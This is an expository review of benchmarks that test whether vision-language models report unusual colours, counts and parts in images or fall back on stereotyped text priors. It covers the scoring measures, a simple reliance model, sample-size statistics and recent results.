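Luo and colleagues built their benchmark, ViLP, from 300 questions that strongly suggest an answer. Each question is paired with three images, and each image requires a different one-word answer. One question asks for the tall animal with the longest neck. The words suggest a giraffe, but the right answer may be an elephant or a camel, depending on the image.

The design has three requirements:

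- The question alone should make the stereotyped answer very likely.
- With a contradicting image, the unusual answer should be clearly right and the stereotyped one clearly wrong.
- The unusual answer should be very unlikely without the image.

Luo and colleagues express these as probability thresholds, but in practice they relied on human judgement and then checked the result with a model. Without any images, GPT-4o gave the stereotyped answer to 92% of the questions and almost never gave an unusual one. Each question has two contradicting images so that a model can't succeed on both by learning one alternative to the stereotype.

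One version of the test states the usual fact before the question, for example that a violin usually has four strings. The other version omits the statement, so comparing the two lets us examine the objection about leading prompts. The statement lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on the contradicting images from 42% to 35% but raised GPT-4o's from 56% to 66%. Luo and colleagues suggest that it helped GPT-4o by making clear what the question was about. Without the statement, GPT-4o still did worse on the contradicting images than on the matching ones, where it scored about 88%.

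Vo and colleagues also complain that some ViLP questions are ambiguous even without the extra statement. In one example, the question is which animal in the image stores fat in its humps, and the image shows a horse with humps, which is arguably no longer a horse. People still scored over 98% on the contradicting images, though Luo and colleagues added to the lists of accepted answers after hearing the participants' answers, which may have raised that figure a little.

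### Yes/no, multiple choice or open answers

Yes/no questions are easy to score, but a model's preference for one answer can distort the result. Chen and colleagues ask "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" about both images in a pair. Naming both numbers makes the question less leading, but the correct answer is still "yes" for the matching image and "no" for the contradicting one. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% on matching images and 0% on contradicting ones, the largest possible gap, even if it had no expectation about how many wings chickens have. Asking the reverse question as well would expose this.

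Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. Chen and colleagues offer four options in random order, including the right answer for each of the two images. This makes prior-following errors easy to identify. But the options also show the model the stereotyped answer, and mentioning six wings may prompt it to check a detail it would otherwise have overlooked.

Open questions give no such hints and are closest to how people use chatbots, but they are harder to score. Luo and colleagues asked for single words and compiled lists of synonyms and plurals. Cambrian-8B often wrote longer answers instead, so it scored 9% on the contradicting images in the version with the added statement. When the researchers read those longer answers and credited the correct ones, its score rose to 48%. Sun and colleagues have a language model judge open answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and a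 description of what counts as right or stereotyped, but not the image, so its own interpretation of the image can't affect the score. Sun and colleagues also ask about the same images in all three formats, so they can check whether a result depends on the format.

### Which banana does the question mean?

"What color is a banana?" is ambiguous beside a picture of a blue banana, because it could refer to that banana or to bananas in general. Malik and Johansson avoided this problem by writing "this tomato". Golovanevsky and colleagues showed how much the wording matters by asking three models two questions about the same recoloured objects. The models were right in 82–84% of cases when asked "What color is this strawberry?", where the correct answer is the colour in the picture, but in only 38–47% when asked "What color are most strawberries?", where the correct answer is the usual colour.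 The picture therefore influenced answers to a question that wasn't about it, and this was the models' most common error, the opposite of a prior-following error.

Adding "in this image" makes it as clear as "this" does that a question is about the picture. Researchers can also check that a model answers differently when asked about the picture and when asked about what is usual. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of how models process such conflicts internally, analysed only items for which a model gave the colour in the picture in response to one prompt and the usual colour in response to the other. That is sensible for studying internal processing, but a benchmark can't select items this way because it would exclude the failures it is meant to count.

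### A worked example

The following test item, about a banana, combines these precautions.

| Part | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image | A new, unpublished photograph of one ripe banana, filling about half the frame, on a plain background | Keeps the target large and the picture out of training data |
| Contradicting image | The same photograph with the banana's hue shifted to a clear blue | Changes only the colour |
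| Harmless edit | A barely visible hue shift, still yellow, applied to the matching image with the same software | Gives both images the same editing traces |
| Neutral item | A plain mug of similar size, in the same yellow and the same blue | Tests whether the model can name these colours when it has no strong expectation |
| Blank image | A noise image with the question about the banana | Reveals the model's text prior |
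| Question | "What colour is the banana in this image? Answer with one word." For the mug, only the noun changes | Refers to the picture and suggests no colour |
| Answer key for the blue banana | "Blue" and listed synonyms are right, "yellow" and its synonyms are stereotyped, and anything else is another error | Separates prior-following errors from other mistakes |
| Human check | Three people who don't know the purpose of the test each see one version of each object at a time; the item stays only if all three name the intended colours | Removes failed edits and doubtful shades |

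## How is the comparison turned into a score?

After a model has answered the same question about both images in every pair, researchers summarize its answers in a few scores. There are at least eight scores to choose from, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The table applies eight of them to the results of *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which asked 16 models multiple-choice questions about 554 pairs. In each pair, the contradicting image shows an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The figures are averages over the 16 models.

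| Measure | Formula | CounterCount |
|---|---|---|
| Matching accuracy (*M*) | Right answers on matching images / all matching images | 91.6% |
| Contradicting accuracy (*C*) | Right answers on contradicting images / all contradicting images | 49.5% |
| Contrast gap, or CFAD | *M* − *C* | 42.1 points |
| Relative gap, or RPD | (*M* − *C*) / *M* | 46% |
| Bias rate, or PFER (*B*) | Stereotyped answers on contradicting images / all contradicting images | 39.1% |
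| Stereotyped share of errors, or CCR | *B* / (1 − *C*) | 77% |
| Unchanged answers | Pairs with the same answer to both images / all pairs | Between 31% and 48% |
| Both right | Pairs with two right answers / all pairs | Between 41% and 50% |

Chen and colleagues coined the names CFAD, RPD and CCR for CDH-Bench. The term "bias rate" comes from Vo and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues call the same quantity the prior-following error rate (PFER). The last two measures depend on which answers belong to the same pair, so the averages give only a range of possible values for them.

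### What the gap leaves in

Accuracy on contradicting images is low for a model that ignores the image, but also for one that looks and misreads it. Subtracting it from matching accuracy is meant to take out this general weakness. It does so only partly, as a bit of rearranging shows:

gap = stereotyped answers + other errors on contradicting images − errors on matching images

For CounterCount, this is 39.1 + 11.4 − 8.4 = 42.1 points. Any mistake on a matching image makes the gap smaller, whatever caused the mistake.

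The gap can be negative. On the yes/no questions in CDH-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% on matching images and 90.3% on contradicting ones. Its matching accuracy was the lowest of the eight models in the main comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious model may tend to answer "no" when a question mentions both the normal and the odd version of a thing. That habit would lower accuracy on matching images, where the right answer is "yes", and so shrink the gap.

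The relative gap adjusts for differences in matching accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct and GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same gap, 42 and 41 points. But the Qwen model's matching accuracy was only 74%, so its gap was 57% of that accuracy, compared with 43% for GPT-5.4 mini. Chen and colleagues treat matching accuracy as a model's baseline capability. This overestimates that capability, because a model can score well on matching images from its text prior alone.

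### Which wrong answer did the model give?

The bias rate and the stereotyped share of errors both count prior-following errors, but the bias rate divides them by all contradicting images, while the stereotyped share divides them by all errors. On the 300 contradicting images in CDH-Bench, Kimi K2.5 made 106 errors, of which 91 were the stereotyped answer, and GPT-5.4 mini made 140, of which 110 were. Kimi therefore has the higher stereotyped share (86% against 79%) and the lower bias rate (30% against 37%). A model with very few errors can still have a stereotyped share of 100%, because the share measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

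With four options, a model that picked its wrong answers at random would choose the stereotyped one a third of the time. With yes/no questions, every error on a contradicting image is the stereotyped answer, so the stereotyped share of errors is always 100% and carries no information. Chen and colleagues leave this share out of their main yes/no results, but they seem to have accidentally included it in their combined figures for the Qwen models. The combined share for Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct is 86.8%, which is, after rounding, the average of its multiple-choice share, 73.5%, and the yes/no share, 100%.

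Vo and colleagues introduced the bias rate to help distinguish reliance on memorised facts from an inability to count. It is probably the most direct of the simple measures, but it can fall without accuracy rising. When Sun and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-38B a crop of the relevant part of each contradicting image, its bias rate fell by 2.8 points and its accuracy by 5.7 points. More of its answers were vague, off the point or otherwise neither right nor stereotyped.

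The gap and the bias rate can also rank models differently. In PriVE-Bench, the gap was 31.6 points for GPT-5 and 21.2 for Gemma-3-12B. Yet Gemma gave the stereotyped answer slightly more often, on 53.9% of contradicting images compared with 51.3% for GPT-5. Gemma's gap was smaller mainly because it got 39% of the matching images wrong.

### Keeping the pairs together

Suppose a model scores 80% on images that match the stereotype and 60% on images that contradict it. It could be right about both images in anywhere from 40% to 60% of the pairs. Researchers have to score each pair as a unit to find the actual figure.

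The share of unchanged answers, which Malik and Johansson reported alongside accuracy, can be calculated without an answer key. It shows whether the image affects the answer, but not whether it does so sensibly. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) uses the opposite quantity, the share of pairs in which the answer changes, for a different task: judging whether a picture and text together are harmful. Each harmful example has a minimally edited harmless twin. The paper also reports the share of pairs with both verdicts right, because a superficial trigger can change a model's verdict and so inflate the first share. With only two possible verdicts, the difference between these shares is the proportion of pairs in which the model called the harmful example harmless and its twin harmful. Colour questions have more possible answers, so a changed answer may also be wrong in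 some other way, as some of FLAVA's were in the 2022 colour test.

The both-right score gives credit only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies this rule to 150 pairs of images that a common vision encoder confuses. *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two images with two questions and awards "question accuracy" only when the model answers a question correctly for both images. Question accuracy was always lower than the share of images for which a model answered both questions correctly, mainly because models gave the same answer to a question regardless of the image. Because the two images need different answers, a model that ignores them and repeats the same answer scores zero, but random guessing still scores 25% on yes/no questions and about 6% on questions with four options. A low score doesn't show whether the model repeated the stereotype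 or misread the images.

All these measures count only the model's final answer, which may hide smaller effects. If the banana turns from yellow to blue and the probability of "yellow" falls from 95% to 60%, the answer is still "yellow", although the image clearly had some influence. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

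sensitivity = Σ *P*(word | image) × log [*P*(word | image) / *P*(word | altered image)]

In Zhang's experiments, the altered image is the same picture with the relevant region blurred, but the formula works equally well for comparing a matching image with a contradicting one. In the banana example, the result is about 0.33 if "blue" takes up the rest of the probability. Zhang calls a model insensitive if its result is below 0.05. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and a large shift can be toward the wrong answer. On one of the benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on 25% of the items where its probabilities moved most and 15% of those where they moved least.

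### A simple model of looking and guessing

None of these scores is visual reliance itself. To see how they relate to it, suppose that a model answers from the image with probability *v* and then reads it correctly with probability *a*. Otherwise it answers from the words, and gives the stereotyped answer with probability *s*. Then:

matching accuracy = *va* + (1 − *v*)*s*

contradicting accuracy = *va*

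gap = (1 − *v*)*s*

If we know *s*, we can work backwards: *v* = 1 − gap / *s*, and *a* = contradicting accuracy / *v*. This is an illustration, not an established way of scoring models, and it rests on strong assumptions:

- Each answer comes entirely from the image or entirely from the words.
- The model uses matching and contradicting images equally often, and reads them equally well.
- A guess from the words is never right by luck on a contradicting image.
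- The model guesses the stereotype as often when it ignores a real image as when it gets a blank one.
- The model is no more likely to ignore the image on items where its text prior is strong.

The last assumption is doubtful in view of the link that Fang and colleagues found between stronger priors and more errors.

In the 2022 colour test, LXMERT scored 0.72 on matching images and 0.11 on contradicting ones, a difference of 0.61. It gave the stereotyped colour for 0.69 of the black images. So *v* = 1 − 0.61/0.69, or about 0.12, and *a* = 0.11/*v*, or about 0.95 if *v* is not rounded first. On this reading, LXMERT used the picture for about one object in eight, and nearly always gave the right colour when it did.

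The estimate of *v* is fairly stable, but the estimate of *a* is not. If *s* were 0.72, *v* would be 0.15 and *a* would drop to 0.72. If *s* were 0.66, *v* would be 0.08 and *a* would be 1.45, which is impossible for a probability. A change of 0.03 in *s* corresponds to about three of the 109 objects, so LXMERT's apparent skill at reading colours is not well established.

For FLAVA, which scored 0.74, 0.69 and 0.08, the formulas give a *v* of 0.38 and an *a* of 1.84. The calculation fails because FLAVA correctly identified most of the black images as black, so its score of 0.08 can't be used as the value of *s*.

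We can still bound *v* without knowing *s*. Since *a* can't exceed 1, *v* is at least the contradicting accuracy. Since *s* can't exceed 1 either, *v* is at most 1 minus the gap. This puts *v* between 0.69 and 0.95 for FLAVA and between 0.11 and 0.39 for LXMERT. The ranges don't overlap, so under the remaining assumptions FLAVA relied on the pictures more than LXMERT did, whatever the two models' priors were.

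LXMERT's results on neutral objects show that *v* isn't a fixed property of a model. LXMERT named the right colour for 47% of these objects, but when it was given a black image instead, its answers matched the original colour only 5% of the time. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the 47%, and *v* must have been at least 0.44 on these objects. With only 19 objects, that figure is imprecise, but it is hard to reconcile with 0.12.

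### Testing the model against other results

The equations can also be tested without a blank image. A model's bias rate, the probability that it gives the stereotyped answer to a contradicting image, should equal the gap, because the formula for both is (1 − *v*)*s*. In CounterCount the gap and the bias rate are nearly equal, at 42.1 and 39.1 points. For GPT-5 in PriVE-Bench they are 31.6 and 51.3, so the equations fail badly there. One likely reason is that PriVE-Bench includes yes/no questions, where a model that misreads a contradicting image gives the stereotyped answer even if the error had nothing to do with the stereotype.

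Psychologists use almost the same equations for people, in a method called process dissociation. In the experiment in *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, participants saw a face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* applies the method to people who have to report what they see themselves while an on-screen figure sees something different. In both cases, some trials make the automatic response correct and others make it wrong, and the estimates are:

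control = *P*(right when the two agree) − *P*(wrong when they conflict)

automatic response = *P*(wrong when they conflict) / (1 − control)

If *a* is 1, "control" is *v* and the "automatic response" is *s*. The psychologists estimate the automatic part from errors on conflicting trials, so they don't need a blank stimulus. Doing the same here would avoid the problem with FLAVA. But their tasks have only two answers, and with more options, only stereotyped errors should count as automatic. Counted this way, the CounterCount averages give a *v* of 91.6% − 39.1% = 52.5% and an *s* of 39.1%/47.5%, or 82%. If *a* were 1, contradicting accuracy would equal *v*, and it is quite close, at 49.5%.

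The assumption that each answer comes from a single source is probably wrong, even where the totals fit it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open-weight models an image and a written passage that supported different answers. They made the sources less reliable by blurring the image or replacing words in the passage. They then used each model's preferences with the passage alone, the image alone and neither to predict its preference with both. A rule that follows whichever source makes the model more confident explained 45–61% of the variation in preferences. A rule that adds the evidence from both, with a fixed weight for each source, explained 69–86%.

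Their experiments concern a passage in the prompt rather than a prior from training, but similar blending could happen with a banana. Suppose the words favour "yellow" over "blue" by 20 to 1, while the image favours "blue" by 7 to 1. If the model weights both fully, the combined odds are 20 to 7, and it answers "yellow" with a probability of 74%. Under the simple model, most of these answers would count as ignoring the image, although the image lowered the probability of "yellow" from 95% to 74% in every case. *v* is therefore safer to read as a summary of the answers than as a description of what happens inside the model.

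### Equal gaps, different reliance

With these cautions, the equations are useful for showing how scores can mislead. The four models in this table are invented.

| Model | *v* | *a* | *s* | Matching accuracy | Contradicting accuracy | Gap | Relative gap | Stereotyped share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 100% | 92% | 72% | 20 | 22% | 71% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 45% | 20 | 31% | 36% |
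| C | 80% | 45% | 100% | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% | 31% |
| D | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% | 10% | 8 | 44% | 9% |

Models A and B have the same gap, although A uses the image far more often. B's guesses are more varied, so it scores lower on the matching half when it ignores the image. Model C uses the image as often as A but misreads it more than half the time, and its relative gap makes it look more dependent on its priors than B. Model D hardly uses the image at all but has the smallest gap, because its accuracy is low on both halves.

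VisualBERT is a real example of a model like D. Its scores of 0.23 and 0.08 only place *v* between 0.08 and 0.85, so we learn almost nothing from the colour test about how much it relied on the pictures. A gap is informative only when matching accuracy is high.

### How many pairs are enough?

The gap is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, where *b* is the number of pairs in which the model is right only about the matching image, *c* is the number in which it is right only about the contradicting image, and *n* is the total number of pairs. Pairs with two right or two wrong answers count toward *n* but not toward *b* or *c*. A benchmark is a sample of the pairs its designers could have made, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap.

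If there were no real gap, each of the *b* + *c* lopsided pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The McNemar test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. The result changed for eight of them, seven in one direction and one in the other. The traditional exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.070, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which gives less weight to the exact split observed and produces a *p*-value of 0.039. Across 9,595 scenarios, the mid-*p* test's false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%, while the exact test was more conservative than necessary.

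For the margin of error, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models before and after extra training on the same 100 questions, uses this formula:

standard error = √[(*b* + *c*) − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*] / *n*

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The next table applies this formula to an imaginary model that gets only the matching image right in 30% of pairs and only the contradicting image right in 10%, so the gap is 20 points.

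| Pairs | *b* and *c* | 95% interval for the gap | Mid-*p* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 and 2 | −6 to 46 points | 0.18 |
| 100 | 30 and 10 | 8 to 32 points | 0.001 |
| 300 | 90 and 30 | 13 to 27 points | Below 0.0001 |

With 20 pairs, we can't rule out that the model has no gap. With 100, we can be confident that it has one, but we can't tell whether it is large or small. Larger gaps take fewer pairs to detect. In the scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues examined, the mid-*p* test needed an average of 24 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 35 points, 43 pairs for 25 points and 104 for 15 points. They warn against planning a study from these averages, since the number of pairs needed depends heavily on the accuracies involved.

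The interval for 20 pairs is only approximate, because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution that small samples don't follow well. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such formulas for single accuracies on simulated data. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst near 0% and 100%, where many scores in this field lie. If a model gets all 20 matching images right, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

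Comparing two models is harder than showing that one of them has a gap. If both had the margins in the table and their errors were unrelated, the margin for the difference between their gaps would be about 17 points with 100 pairs and 10 points with 300. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises giving both models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. This usually reduces the uncertainty, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

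These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. Vo and colleagues showed each of their 91 altered animals at three sizes and asked two versions of the counting question, which gives 546 answers per model but from only 91 animals. In the fashion part of PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues made 455 contradicting images from 76 originals. If a model always did equally well on every version of the same original, those 455 images would provide only as much information as 76 independent ones, and the true standard error would be about 2.4 times what the simple formula gives. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for such groups. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones.

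## Do recent models report an object's unusual colour?

In the 2022 colour test, LXMERT usually missed an object's unusual colour and FLAVA usually named it. The three open models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested in 2025 did better still, naming unusual colours almost as reliably as ordinary ones. Recent models usually report a bold new colour when it covers the whole object, although they have a different problem with such pictures. Text priors still influence their answers when an object is only partly coloured.

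### Blue strawberries and giant flies

The 2025 dataset, Visual CounterFact, covers colour and size. To find objects with a typical colour, Golovanevsky and colleagues started with a survey in which people listed the attributes of everyday things. They kept the 190 objects for which at least 30% of respondents mentioned a particular colour. They then used GPT-4o to generate typical colours for the categories in two large image collections. The finished dataset has 575 pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one recoloured.

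For the size part, GPT-4o estimated the objects' real sizes, and the researchers paired objects that differed at least tenfold. They then resized the cut-out objects to reverse which was bigger, making a fly bigger than a strawberry, for example. Both objects stand on the same dashed line so that the enlarged one doesn't just look closer to the camera. There are 877 such pairs.

LLaVA-NeXT answered questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" correctly for two fewer objects out of 575 when the objects were recoloured. Qwen2-VL got nine fewer right and Janus-Pro about 24 fewer. Their contrast gaps were therefore 0.3, 1.6 and 4.2 points, compared with 61 for LXMERT in 2022. The two tests used different pictures, so the comparison is inexact, but the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The gaps for size were between 4 and 8 points.

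The three models also got 13–18% of the ordinary colour pictures wrong. A text prior can't easily explain these errors, since it would have helped the models on those pictures. Many of the errors may be disagreements about what to call a shade. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed six models plain squares of colour. On 111 vivid, typical samples, Janus-Pro gave the same names as people 98% of the time. On a full set of 330 samples, which included duller and in-between shades, it agreed with formulas that predict human colour names only about 81% of the time, close to its 83% on the recoloured objects.

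### When the question isn't about the picture

The three models that Golovanevsky and colleagues tested often gave the colour in the picture even when asked what colour most strawberries are. They also relied on the picture when asked how two objects generally compare in size. When the picture reversed the usual sizes, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on these questions fell from 97% to 23% and LLaVA-NeXT's fell from 90% to 32%, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

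*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* repeated the colour part in 2026 with five open models and 467 of the objects. All five scored at least 86% when asked for the colour of the object in the picture, and recolouring lowered their accuracy by at most 7.3 points. The table shows the results for the question "What color is a strawberry usually?" The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learned in training.

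| Model | Usual colour, beside an ordinary picture | Usual colour, beside a recoloured picture | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 73.0 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 59.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 48.4 |

These models rely on the image too much. On recoloured objects, a model that always gave the colour in the picture would pass the first question every time and fail the second, and Qwen2.5-VL 3B comes close to this. A model that always gave the usual colour would do the opposite.

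It is fair to say that LXMERT ignored images of stereotyped objects, but these five models have nearly the opposite fault, so the claim doesn't hold for vision-language models in general. Relying heavily on the image can also cause errors. If someone photographs a green tomato and asks what colour tomatoes usually are, the model should answer from its text prior, and "green" is wrong. A test with questions only about the picture would miss this error.

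The larger model did better in both the Qwen and PaliGemma families. Size can't be the only factor, though, because LLaVA-NeXT 7B did much worse than the Qwen model of the same size.

A model asked for a strawberry's usual colour can read the answer from an ordinary picture even if it knows nothing about strawberries, so high scores with ordinary pictures don't show that it knows the colour. Some of the failures with recoloured pictures could therefore come from missing knowledge. But in 2025 experiments, Golovanevsky and colleagues got the models to give the usual colour in 46–57% of the failed cases by adjusting their internal activity, so missing knowledge can't explain those failures. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, which mainly studies the attention heads that settle such conflicts inside a model, also concludes that the models often have both colours available and choose the wrong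 one for the question.

### A larger gap with coloured animals

One recent test found a larger gap. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used six animals with distinct colours, including green frogs, orange tigers and pink flamingos. They had Gemini generate realistic pictures of the animals and then change each animal's colour to one of the other five. Two people who didn't know the intended colours labelled every picture, and the researchers kept only the pictures that both labelled with the intended colour. This left 120 realistic pictures and 120 recoloured ones.

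In these tests, published in October 2026, Qwen3-VL 32B answered correctly for 91.7% of the ordinary animals and 70.0% of the recoloured ones, a gap of almost 22 points. The model scored 100% on plain shapes in the same six colours, so it could name the colours. It could also identify them on animals, since its accuracy on the recoloured ones rose to 96.7% when the prompt included 16 solved examples.

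The question may help explain why the gap was larger than in Visual CounterFact. Wang and colleagues asked "What color is the animal in this image?" and listed six possible answers, always including the animal's usual colour, while Golovanevsky and colleagues listed none. The animals also stood in natural scenery, while the objects in Visual CounterFact had white backgrounds. The models differed too, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

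For other models, Wang and colleagues give only a combined score for ordinary and recoloured animals. It was 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B, 83.7% for InternVL3.5 38B and 78.8% for Qwen3.5 27B. These scores don't show the gap between the two, but they are lower than the scores on the plain shapes, where all three models also reached 100%.

A November 2026 benchmark by Lin and colleagues provides little evidence about colour in particular, although it seems to show a much bigger problem. GPT-4.1 scored 58.9% on images that violate an expected attribute, such as a black banana, and 86.1% on ordinary images. For each image, the measure takes the lowest score across six questions, only one of which asks for a colour. GPT-4.1 also tended to favour certain positions in the list of answers, choosing the first option about twice as often as the fifth.

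### Colouring an apple a little at a time

All these tests change the colour completely. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead varies how much of an object is coloured. Its dataset, Graded Color Attribution, consists of black-and-white line drawings. A program colours small square patches at random places inside the outline until they cover a set share of the object. There are 13 levels, from 0% to 100%, and each level adds patches to those from the level before.

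Some drawings show an object in its typical colour, such as a red apple, and others show one in an untypical colour, such as a blue strawberry. The rest show circles, triangles and other plain shapes, which serve as neutral items because they have no typical colour.

Nemitz and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B the same question about each drawing, such as "What color is the apple in the image?" They also tested 173 people from the United Kingdom and the United States, none of whom had a diagnosed colour vision deficiency. Each person judged 90 drawings by pressing a button for white, the colour under test, or a third colour that wasn't in the picture.

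| Share of the object coloured | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never named a colour | Never named a colour | Named a colour in 15–25% of cases |
| 20%, in the typical colour | Named it in about 30% of cases | Named it in most cases | Named it in most cases |
| More than 55% | Named it almost every time | Named it almost every time | Named it almost every time |

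People answered similarly whether they saw a typical object, an untypical one or a plain shape. The models' answers for shapes were similar to people's, and no model named a colour for a shape at 0% colour. The models differed from people mainly when the drawing showed a recognisable object. Even Opus 4.6, which matched the human answers up to 10% colour, named the colour far more often than people did between 20% and 40%.

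### Why partial colour exposes the prior

A text prior changes an answer only when the evidence from the picture is weak enough for the prior to outweigh it. People switched from "white" to naming the colour when roughly 30% of the drawing was coloured, a ratio of 3 parts colour to 7 parts white. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without a prior switches at the same point, and that for another model the word "apple" doubles the odds of "red". The second model needs only half that ratio, 3 to 14, which it reaches when about 18% of the apple is red.

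At 20%, the model with the prior answers "red" and the other answers "white". At 100%, both answer "red", so their answers don't show which model has the prior. The same is true of a completely blue apple, because the picture supports "blue" so strongly that both models answer correctly even when the prior doubles the odds of "red". A contrast gap near zero on fully recoloured objects therefore shows that the picture outweighs any prior, but the model may still have one.

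The drawings with no colour also avoid a problem with the black images used in 2022. When FLAVA answered "black" for those images, the answer didn't reveal which colour it associated with the object. An empty outline still shows which object the question is about, but gives no evidence for its usual colour.

"White" isn't the only sensible answer, since an outline of an apple on white paper could be an apple that nobody has coloured in. People had a button marked "white", which may have prompted that answer, while the question to the models listed no options. But ambiguity about white paper can't be the whole explanation, because the models got the same question about shapes and never named a colour for an empty one. The exact rate at which the models name a colour for an uncoloured object is less certain. According to an appendix to the paper, they followed their own colour rules nearly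 100% of the time at 0% colour, which is hard to reconcile with naming a colour in as many as 25% of cases.

A test with grey photographs gave a similar result. In September 2026, *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* reported tests of three open models on photographs of 708 kinds of object with all colour removed. When asked for the visible colour, the models answered "gray" for only 15–23% of them. That probably overstates the problem, because a swan in a grey photograph still looks white and a raven still looks black. One of the three models could name the typical colour of only 4% of the objects when asked for it directly, so most of its wrong answers about the visible colour probably did not come from remembering the object's typical colour.

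### Could something else explain the early answers?

To test whether the models overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured, Nemitz and colleagues asked them for the percentage. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to guess too high, which may explain some of their early answers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were close to the true figures, but they also usually named a typical colour when it covered only a fifth of the object.

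The drawings of objects also contain more lines than the shapes do. Before any colouring, about 34% of an object's area was black or grey, compared with 14% of a shape's. The researchers allowed for this when they studied whether the models kept to their own rules about how much colour is enough. With the density of the drawings matched, the models still broke these rules more often for typically coloured objects than for shapes, by 5 points for Opus 4.6 and by 25 to 32 points for the other four. People broke their rules 2 points more often for shapes, a difference that could be chance.

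The results for untypical colours are harder to explain, because a prior in favour of red strawberries should not make a model quicker to call a partly blue strawberry blue. Yet the models also broke their own rules more often for untypically coloured objects than for shapes, usually by naming the colour too early. Nemitz and colleagues think that recognising the object evokes its usual colour, which then interferes with the answer. Alternatively, models may treat a drawing of a real thing like a page in a colouring book, where any colour counts as the object's colour and white means unfinished. That would explain the early answers for both typical and untypical colours, but not why models named a colour for empty drawings (0% coloured). The empty drawings are therefore the best evidence here for a text prior about particular objects.

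### Stated rules and actual answers

Nemitz and colleagues asked each model for a rule stating what share of an object must be coloured before the object counts as that colour. The model gave its rule either before or after seeing the drawing and answering. GPT-5-mini's answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a strong typical colour.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a picture of an apple that was 10% red. It set the threshold for calling the apple red at 30% and described the apple as "predominantly white", but still answered "red". When it had to state a rule before seeing the picture, it set the threshold at 65% and answered "white". The order of the questions can therefore change whether the model follows the picture or its prior, even when its description of the picture is roughly right.

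People didn't keep strictly to their rules either. Those who gave a threshold at the start of the survey put it at 60% on average but began naming the colour at about 33%. Those who gave it at the end said 52% but had begun naming the colour at about 26%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency to overestimate how much of a scene a colour covers. Earlier research put that error at 10–20%, so it may explain only part of the difference. People made the same mistake with apples as with triangles, so their expectations about apples can't explain it.

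## Do recent models report unusual counts, parts and situations?

Recent models usually report an obvious change of colour, but they often miss an extra leg. In five tests from 2025 and 2026 of unusual counts, parts and scenes, average accuracy on images that contradict the stereotype ranges from 17% to 75%. Some of this range comes from the choice of models, but more of it seems to come from what the researchers changed in the images and how they scored the answers.

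### One leg too many

The lowest scores come from VLMBias, a 2025 benchmark by Vo and colleagues. In six of its seven domains, a model can give the usual answer without the image. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about 66 ordinary images, so they had learned the subjects' usual features. The table shows their average results on the altered images and GPT-5's accuracy from a later test.

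| Domain | Change | Five models: right | Five models: expected answer | GPT-5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% | 5% |
| Logos | An altered emblem, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6% | 93% | 15% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9% | 89% | 26% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26% | 68% | 85% |
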